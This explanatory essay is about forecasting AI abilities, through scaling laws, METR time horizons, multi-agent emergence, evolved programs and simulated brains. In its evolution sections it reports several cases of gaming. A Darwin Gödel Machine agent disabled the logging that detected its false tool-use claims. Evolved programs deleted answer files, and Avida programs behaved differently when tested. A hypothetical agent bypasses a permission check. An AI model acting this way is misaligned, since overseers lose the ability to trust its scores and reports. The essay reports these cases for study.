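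Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, it counts as correct only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right half the time gets the whole answer right with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. With a per-token accuracy of 0.8 the figure is 11%, with 0.9 it is 35%, and with 0.99 it is 90%. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A short test makes the start of the curve look even flatter, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

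The jump still matters after this explanation, because people often care about the all-or-nothing score, for example when a single wrong token makes a program crash. But the explanation makes the jump easier to forecast. For a ten-token answer, a forecaster can measure per-token accuracy in small models, extrapolate it to a larger model and raise the result to the tenth power. Forecasting the score on long answers requires a very precise extrapolation. If the answer has 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.97 gives a score of 5% and an accuracy of 0.99 gives 37%.

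Harsh marking doesn't account for every jump either. Du, Zeng and colleagues found that comparable models with equal loss perform equally well, but also that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used smoother scores. A forecaster who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate when a model will cross it, but finding the threshold usually requires training a model that crosses it.

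### Forecasting scores from smaller models

More recent studies try to predict test scores directly. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that a simple formula fitted the results on twelve popular tests:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

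*Q* is the share of questions the model gets right, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and *C* is the amount of computation used in training. If α is 0.3, ten times the computation halves the left-hand side. A model's score would then rise from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases in computation. On a chart with a narrow range of sizes, this rise could easily look like a sudden leap.

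Krajewski and colleagues used the smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. But when fitting the formula they left out any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores are too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it has started to show, whereas the worry in 2022 was about abilities that had not yet started to show.

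In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) started forecasting earlier by giving weak models help with the questions. They showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Models that scored almost nothing unaided then got some answers right, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the help increased. Extra help had much the same effect as extra scale, so the researchers could fit one curve to both, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would score alone.

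One test used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to predict the mathematics score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, whereas an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of questions, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Ordinary curves were sometimes far off. A curve fitted to the two smallest models of one family predicted a score of nearly 100% for the largest, which scored 12%.

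Hinting also has weaknesses. Forecasts based on hidden words alone were much too low over long extrapolations, and those based on partial solutions were much too high, so averaging the two worked well partly because the errors cancelled. With a stronger model, the mean error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points when they used one run at each size. Only one of their five model families was built by the same recipe at many sizes, so it is hard to know how well the method would work for a company planning its next model.

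Anyone who forecasts with a curve of fixed shape also assumes that abilities develop in broadly similar ways. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Some scores level off, and some get worse as models grow. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore trained a neural network to make the forecasts, using records of 144 training runs. It used the first fifth of a new run to predict the model's scores on 66 tasks over the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for standard curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave those curves the model's true future loss.

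Hu and colleagues found that the standard curves' error was about four times as large for models with different designs and training data as for new runs of the models used to fit the curves. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such curves, because forecasters should expect designs and training data to change over several years.

All these methods forecast scores on existing tests, so they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for, however smoothly it grows. For example, researchers had no benchmark for emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples) before they came across it.

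### How post-training widens the spread

Forecasts from pre-training become less reliable once developers turn the model into an assistant or agent. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on hard tests. The correlation was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Du, Zeng and colleagues had found a much closer link, but the models they compared were more alike.

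Patel and colleagues got a better ranking by having each model read expert solutions. At every token, they recorded how uncertain the model was and whether it would have chosen the expert's token. They combined these measurements in a formula, tuned it on some of the tests and tried it on others, and the correlation rose to 0.81. A model can apparently recognise the right next step before it can reliably find a whole solution, so its responses to expert solutions can be used to predict an ability before it appears.

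Another approach is to forecast the best score that post-training can achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pre-training computation, they estimated a score ceiling that 98% of post-trained models stay below. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the ceiling on a test of general knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions, so post-training made much more difference to those two abilities.

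Zhang and colleagues then fitted the ceiling to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, because developers were getting better results from the same pre-training. Knowing how much computation went into pre-training helps a forecaster estimate how good a model could become, but its actual performance depends on later decisions that its developers may not have made yet.

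### A trend tested against its own extrapolation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks ability in a unit that doesn't depend on one test. The unit is a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a certain type of program, took people a few seconds. Making a financial program run thirty times faster took them eight hours.

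To find the horizon *h*, they fitted a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, this is one half whatever β is. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than *h*. If it is five times shorter, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, but only half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

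Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. If that trend continued for another twenty months, the horizon would be 2^(20/7) hours, or a little over seven, in November 2026. Their confidence interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, and even the shortest doubling time in that range gives only about 13 hours. Models were soon well ahead of the seven-month trend, which gives a little over three hours for March 2026. That month, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

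A forecaster who had extended only the recent part of the record would have done better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 but found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the faster rate gives about seven hours by March 2026, which is still below the estimate for Opus 4.6 but much closer, and about 25 hours by November. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might have sped up since 2024, but a few good models can look like an acceleration by chance. Forecasters could not tell from the curve which part of the past to extend, and the choice changes the November forecast by a factor of more than three.

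In early 2026, the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure.

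METR's tasks have been getting too short to measure what models can do. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so they are of little use for measuring a horizon of 12 hours. Estimates become very imprecise near the limit of a task set. Cotra gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, though even the low end is above the seven-month trend. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

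The trend's doubling time seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fitted other models to METR's data and found one that predicted successes better than METR's own method, which suggests that a single 50% figure omits useful information.

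A more serious question is how far the horizons apply to ordinary work. When METR timed repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes one person an hour could take another a full day. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those with little feedback, though Kwa and colleagues found that performance on messier tasks was improving at a similar rate. Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own internal work, and that the gap is growing.

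METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Forecasters therefore have some reason to expect slower progress on tasks whose answers can't be checked, but a trend fitted to software tasks does not measure how much slower.

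### Could text prediction produce alien abilities?

In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) proposes a limit on the abilities that can emerge. He argues that a language model learns skills indirectly, because they help it predict text. For example, working out what a character in a story wants, and which events the character knows about, helps the model predict what the character will say next. But humans wrote the text, so human abilities should be enough to understand it. If so, learning to predict human text should not lead to "alien abilities", meaning abilities unknown to humankind.

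Nolfi doesn't claim that this keeps models safe or at a human level. A model could combine the skills of many people and take in very long passages without forgetting any of them. His argument would still narrow the forecast, since the next ability to appear would be one that some human already has. The order in which abilities appear might also be partly predictable. Nolfi cites evidence that models learn compound skills after the simpler skills they combine. For example, they learn to identify checkmate only after they can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones.

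The argument has a gap even for pure text prediction. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, as Yudkowsky's list of factorised numbers showed. Text also contains weather records and gene sequences, which no human composed. A model that got very good at predicting them might do so with skills no human has.

Reinforcement learning raises a larger problem for Nolfi's argument. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strategies that people had not known. He credits this to trial and error, which he said language models did not use. Today's frontier systems do use it in post-training, so by his own reasoning the limit may not apply to them.

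Experiments have given conflicting results on how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to use abilities they already had. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a small model that was trained for much longer and on more varied problems. It solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

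Both results make sense given how the training works. The algorithm can reward only what a model tries. If a model would use some strange method once in a million attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 100,000 attempts. But a model can also reach such a method through many small changes, each of which earns a slightly higher score. AlphaZero started with random moves and reached new strategies this way. Longer training gives a language model more opportunity to do the same, so the human limit probably describes a lightly trained assistant better than a system that has spent most of its training on trial and error.

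New discoveries would not settle whether a model has an alien ability, because a model that proves an open theorem may be using ordinary mathematical skills for longer than any person could, or combining specialities that no one person has. Nolfi allows for both. A reliable method that experts could not follow, even with an explanation, would be much better evidence.

### General intelligence from groups of agents

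General intelligence might also emerge in a group of AI agents when no single member has it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this possibility patchwork AGI. They imagine many agents with different skills and tools coordinating well enough that the group can do what an AGI could. Because most safety research concentrates on individual systems, developers might check every agent carefully and still miss what the agents can do together.

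The arithmetic of the ten-token answer shows how a group could improve suddenly. If a project has ten stages, each handled by a different specialist who succeeds 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds 35% of the time. Now add an agent that catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. Each stage becomes 99% reliable, and the project succeeds 90% of the time, although none of the specialists has improved and the new agent may be unable to do any of their jobs. Someone could have predicted this by measuring the reliability of each stage, but not by watching only for better models.

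Real groups are harder to forecast because agents affect one another. Testing 1,000 agents separately takes 1,000 tests, but testing every pair takes 499,500, and the behaviour of a pair may depend on what each agent has heard from others. Even simple agents can develop ways of interacting that nobody asked for. Nolfi describes groups of robots that researchers selected only for their ability to forage. The robots developed a system of communication, presumably because it helped them find food.

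In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents separately chose a name from a list and scored points if they matched. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds and had no information about the rest of the group. The groups still settled on a single shared name, and a large enough committed minority could later overturn it.

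Anyone who knew the scoring could have predicted that some convention would form, because agents earned points for choosing the same name. It was harder to predict which name would win, because groups sometimes favoured particular names even though the agents had shown no preference when the researchers tested them alone. The bias came from the interaction, so a forecaster would have had to run the whole group to find it.

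## Experiments with evolved programs and agents

Researchers have bred programs, robots and circuits for more than thirty years, leaving a record of what evolutionary search produced and what they expected it to produce. In theory, someone who knows the fitness function can predict that scores will rise, but not how. The record mostly supports this, but it also shows that people often misjudge what their own fitness function rewards.

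### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Small neural networks moved the joints, and both body and network could change from one generation to the next. Sims hoped for creatures that walked or slithered, so his fitness function measured average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), to which Sims contributed, reports that he instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning a somersault to travel further.

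When a pole topples, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so over ten seconds a 2-metre pole averages 0.1 metres a second and a 4-metre pole averages 0.2. Every increase in height raises the score a little, whereas a leg is useless until a network can swing it properly. Sims let each creature settle before scoring began, so that falling over no longer raised its score.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, ran into a similar problem when he tried to evolve jumping. At first he scored creatures by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before. Someone who knew about Sims's creatures might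 have guessed that these would also fall, but probably not that they would somersault.

In other searches, programs exploited the way they were evaluated. In one project, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the fitness function then gave every program a perfect score. In another project, researchers limited each program's processor time, and programs evolved to sleep forever.

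Some surprises were welcome. When Tom Ray set self-copying programs to compete for computer memory and processing time, he expected to spend years adjusting the system before it produced anything interesting. The first time it ran without crashing, parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code. In another experiment, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best to overshoot by a step. One population evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end, which *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* calls "initially a complete surprise". The same counter would presumably have stopped too soon on a longer trail.

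These stories do not show how often evolution surprises people. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions, so nobody had a reason to submit an experiment that went as expected. Ninety surprises would be 9% of a thousand experiments but less than 0.01% of a million. They suggest a survey to measure the rate. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, so some of the unpredictability comes from the forecaster's inexperience.

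### A circuit that its maker could not fully explain

Evolution can exploit more in a physical device than in a simulation. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes evolving a circuit on a real chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer could set. He used a block of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to specify, and started with 50 random bit strings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Many people thought this impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell responded in under 5 nanoseconds, while the 1 kHz tone took over 200,000 times as long to repeat.

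To score a candidate, the computer loaded its bits onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and compared the average output voltages. It kept the best candidate and filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents chosen mainly from the higher-ranked candidates. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant voltage whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit roughly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 it appeared perfect. Thompson's earlier experiments had failed because they checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

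He then tried to find out how the circuit worked by fixing the outputs of cells at constant values. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no chain of connections leading to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he did not know which.

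Thompson had deliberately left out the restrictions that engineers use to keep circuits understandable, so he had reason to expect that the result would exploit the chip's physics, but he could not have predicted which cells would interact. Tests showed that the finished circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, though another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. Tests could therefore predict the circuit's behaviour in familiar conditions, but a forecaster would have had little basis for predicting it in new ones, because nobody knew exactly which properties of the silicon it depended on.

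### Do repeated runs agree?

A single odd result could be a fluke, so some researchers have run the same search many times. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that can perform any of nine logic functions get extra processing time, so they multiply faster. The hardest function, EQU, marks each position where two binary numbers have the same digit, and it earned the largest reward.

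The researchers started 50 populations from the same program, which could copy itself but perform none of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them, by very different paths. Between 51 and 721 ancestors along each path differed from their own parents, and EQU depended on between 17 and 43 instructions. No particular simpler function was essential. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. An observer would have had good reason to dismiss that program, although its descendants were about to take over. When the researchers reversed the mutation, EQU disappeared as well.

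Whether EQU evolved depended heavily on the rewards. When one or two simpler functions earned no reward, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations produced more variants. Lenski and colleagues had expected EQU to evolve much less often in this second case, because selection would no longer preserve the simpler functions from which it is built.

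Knowing the rewards would lower a forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.18 to 0.12 across the 50 populations with full rewards and the 50 that could earn a reward only for EQU. The higher score comes from predicting the overall success rate, 23%, for every population. The lower one comes from predicting 46% for the first group and 0% for the second. The remaining error all comes from the group with full rewards, where a forecast of 46% is barely better than a forecast of 50%.

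Living bacteria show a similar contrast between the score and the way a population achieves it. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* have evolved in identical flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Each day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. They measure fitness by letting samples compete with a reference strain. Researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 generations:

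*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The curve predicts a gain of 3.9% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports a measured gain of 5.1%. A rival curve, on which fitness eventually levels off, predicted only 1.3%. Neither curve had been fitted to the last 10,000 of those generations, for which the first predicted a gain of 1.7% and the rival 0.5%. The measured gain was 2.7%. The first curve correctly predicted that fitness would keep rising, but underestimated how fast.

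Many of the underlying changes also occurred in more than one population. *Experimental Evolution in Plant-Microbe Systems* reports that in two of the populations, the activity of 59 genes had changed in similar ways after 20,000 generations. But the most striking change happened only once. The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which the ancestral bacteria could not use as food when oxygen was present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one population evolved the ability to do so after 15 years and was still the only one after 30. The test of the fitness curve left that population out because the standard measurement does not work on bacteria that eat citrate. The curve's success is therefore not evidence that it could have predicted what happens to a population with a new source of food.

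Biologists disagree about whether this change depended on a rare history of earlier mutations. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue that it did not. They evolved citrate-eating bacteria within weeks by using a different strain and either feeding it only citrate or transferring the cultures weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain also needed to repair a defect in how it absorbs another nutrient, and Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of both changes at about 1 in 10¹⁴. Lenski and others consider these experiments irrelevant to the original one, where the strain and schedule were different.

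If Minnich and Hovde are right, a forecaster who knew about the defect and the feeding schedule could have predicted roughly how rare the ability would be. They estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had grown by the time it appeared, so the expected number of successes by then was one. Even so, there was a 37% chance of no success by that point, and the forecaster could not have used their account to predict which flask would succeed.

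### When a language model writes the variants

In many newer systems, language models propose the changes to programs. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) identifies as the fitness function. AlphaEvolve then runs the usual evolutionary loop. Only the best correct programs return to the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve can keep separate populations or save the best program of each kind.

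AlphaEvolve has produced many record results in mathematics, but its users have had much the same trouble as Sims. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding scores that led to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only by looking at early results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, was a more worrying example. Its developers reported that when they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the logging used to detect such claims. This was similar to the behaviour of the program that deleted the answer files. The exact edit would have been hard to predict, but after decades of digital evolution, a forecaster could reasonably expect trouble whenever candidates can alter something their score depends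 on.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on problems in mathematics and programming. Most often, the language models only adjusted numbers in an existing program, but changes to a program's overall design or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run, so someone with the run's history could have guessed some of the edits.

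The runs also show why a forecaster has to specify which score a prediction is about. The programming problems had public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the contest's judges used. For two of the four systems, improvements on the public tests did not carry over to the private tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. It was easy to predict that evolution would raise the public score, but this was a poor basis for predicting performance on anything else.

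### Searching for hidden weaknesses

In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures systematically. Their tool, AIChilles, runs a human-written program and its evolved replacement on the same valid inputs, searching for cases where the replacement crashes, takes much longer, uses much more memory or gives a worse answer. AI agents propose the inputs, but a weakness counts only if running both programs confirms it.

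AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses in 30 evolved programs, produced by three evolutionary systems and two language models on five tasks, such as scheduling database transactions. Of these weaknesses, 25 involved running time, 11 involved memory, 6 involved the quality of the answer, and 7 were crashes or other failures to run correctly. These figures do not show how often the programs would fail in ordinary use, because the tool searches for bad cases and ignores inputs on which the human-written program does worse. Still, a single bad input can matter a great deal in software that many people depend on, especially if an attacker can find it.

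One crash came from a program that divides work among the specialised parts, called experts, of a large AI model. The human-written version made extra copies of experts one at a time, always copying the busiest. The evolved version saved time by making up to 20 copies at once from a list of the busiest experts. When there were only 8 experts, the list had 8 entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read a ninth.

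Once someone has found those lines, the mistake is easy to understand. Thompson could not read his circuit in this way. The evolved programs start from human-written code, and the language models that modify them also learned from human-written code, so the variants use familiar methods and any programmer can read them line by line. They can still be hard to understand as a whole. One evolutionary system expanded a 45-line human program for assigning AI models to processors to 456 lines. The longer program scored better on the original test cases, but on others it could be much slower and give worse assignments.

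Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies with one of the systems. They first added a warning about the four kinds of weakness to the language model's instructions, but all four still appeared across the five tasks. They then ran AIChilles on every candidate during the search and heavily penalised any that failed. The final programs had no weaknesses that AIChilles could find, but some lost most or all of their advantage over the human versions. The improvement fell from 49% to 3.9% in transaction scheduling, and from 19% to nothing in assigning models to processors. However, the program that shares out work among experts scored higher with the checks than without them.

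The evidence for this remedy is limited because AIChilles both selected the programs and then evaluated them. Selecting against the weaknesses it can find may leave others in place, so a different test would give better evidence that the final programs are sound. Zhou and colleagues also suggest limiting each round to one small change that people can review, which would slow the search but make its results easier to explain.

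### Following a trait through its ancestors

An experiment in Avida shows that testing each program separately can be badly misleading. Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving faster reproduction. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the new program in isolation and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs, though they were far too simple to know they were being tested.

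Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main population. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ten independent tests would have cut this chance to 0.1%, but selection might then have favoured programs that performed the tasks even less often. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

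Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose something similar for AI systems that modify themselves. They would examine the current system, each accepted change, the cumulative effect of many changes, and what later systems inherit. For example, a coding agent might find a way round a permission check. If it keeps no record of the trick, the problem may end there. If it saves the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high score, later agents may use the skill, and a model trained on their work may learn it too.

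Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance. This matters especially when one language model writes all the variants. If the model produces the same trick in 30% of fresh attempts, two unrelated agents will both have it 9% of the time. A researcher could test for inheritance by removing the trick from the ancestor and producing the descendants again, much as Lenski and colleagues reversed a single mutation to see whether EQU survived. Pelleriti and colleagues' software makes such experiments easier because it can return to an earlier point in a run, change the program or the instructions, and repeat the next step.

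Their records also suggest that people could read the full ancestry of many evolved programs. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the line leading to the final dominant program had 344 steps. An AI system that kept modifying itself for years could have a far longer history, with important changes stored in its memories and skills as well as its code.

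## Experiments with simulated animal brains

Bostrom's idea of predicting an emulation's behaviour from the person it copies works only if the copy behaves like the original. Nobody has copied a human brain, but researchers have modelled the nervous systems of small animals for decades. Their best models predict certain reflexes well, though none comes close to reproducing everything the animal does.

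### Building a model and testing it

Researchers usually record neural activity for these models by calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. They can test the finished model by comparing it with new recordings. A stricter test is to switch the same neurons on or off in both the animal and the model. In animals, researchers often do this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

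A small example shows why this test is harder. Suppose that the activity of neuron C depends on neurons A and B:

*c* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

If A and B were always equally active during the recording, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 1, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 all fit perfectly. All these models would also pass a test on new recordings in which A and B are equally active. But if a researcher switches on A alone, the models predict responses of 1, 0 and 5, and at most one of them can be right. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings made without intervening in neural activity often cannot determine a model's parameters.

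### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system, after spending 15 years tracing neurons by hand through printed micrographs. Forty years later, the wiring diagram alone is still not enough to predict the worm's behaviour.

Progress has been much slower than that. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling but does not yet reproduce the worm's ability to learn or to find its preferred temperature. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change the model's sensory input, and its only behaviour so far is to zigzag towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does.

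Zhao and colleagues could check their model neurons against electrical measurements for only five representative cells. They tuned the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated roughly as it is in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were typically off by about 0.28.

The connectome has not been enough partly because many of the worm's signals do not follow its wiring. Randi and colleagues switched on neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they are not wired to. These include neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, of which the worm has more than 300. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no worm simulation included them. Two worms of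 the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their connections.

Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the activity of worm neurons from earlier activity, without using the wiring between the neurons. With recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the error kept falling with more data as it had so far, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

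### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so researchers can watch most of it working at once. For the ZAPBench benchmark, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, about once a second for two hours. They held its head still, left its tail free and showed it flashes, moving patterns and other scenes under nine conditions. Modellers train on part of the recording from eight conditions, then test their predictions on the rest of that recording and on the ninth condition.

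One model predicted future activity directly from video of the brain. Given a short stretch of past activity, it was more accurate than models that used a separate trace for each neuron, but with a longer stretch it had no clear advantage. Under the ninth set of conditions, it predicted the next second more accurately than later seconds. The next second is fairly easy to predict because calcium signals change slowly and one image a second misses the individual spikes by which neurons communicate. Training the model on two other fish first did not help, though this was a single early attempt.

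Wiring has helped to predict neural activity in a smaller part of the fish's brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 connections in one larva's brainstem, which helps hold the eyes steady. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in 20 other fish. This part of the brain therefore seems to work similarly in different fish.

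### How often the fly model was right

The adult fruit fly has the most complete brain model of any animal with complex behaviour. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the connectome of one female fly, with about 50 million connections. They treated every neuron identically, apart from its wiring and whether it excites or inhibits others. If *v* is a neuron's voltage above its resting level in millivolts, *g* is the input it is receiving and *t* is time in milliseconds, then

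d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*)/20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5

When a neuron fires, it changes the *g* of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 for every synapse (point of contact) between them, adding if it excites and subtracting if it inhibits. A neuron fires when its *v* reaches 7, then returns to rest. By these equations, one synapse raises *v* by at most 0.043, so about 160 have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 and took the other numbers from the connectome and earlier studies.

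The researchers concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's base. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 simulation out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

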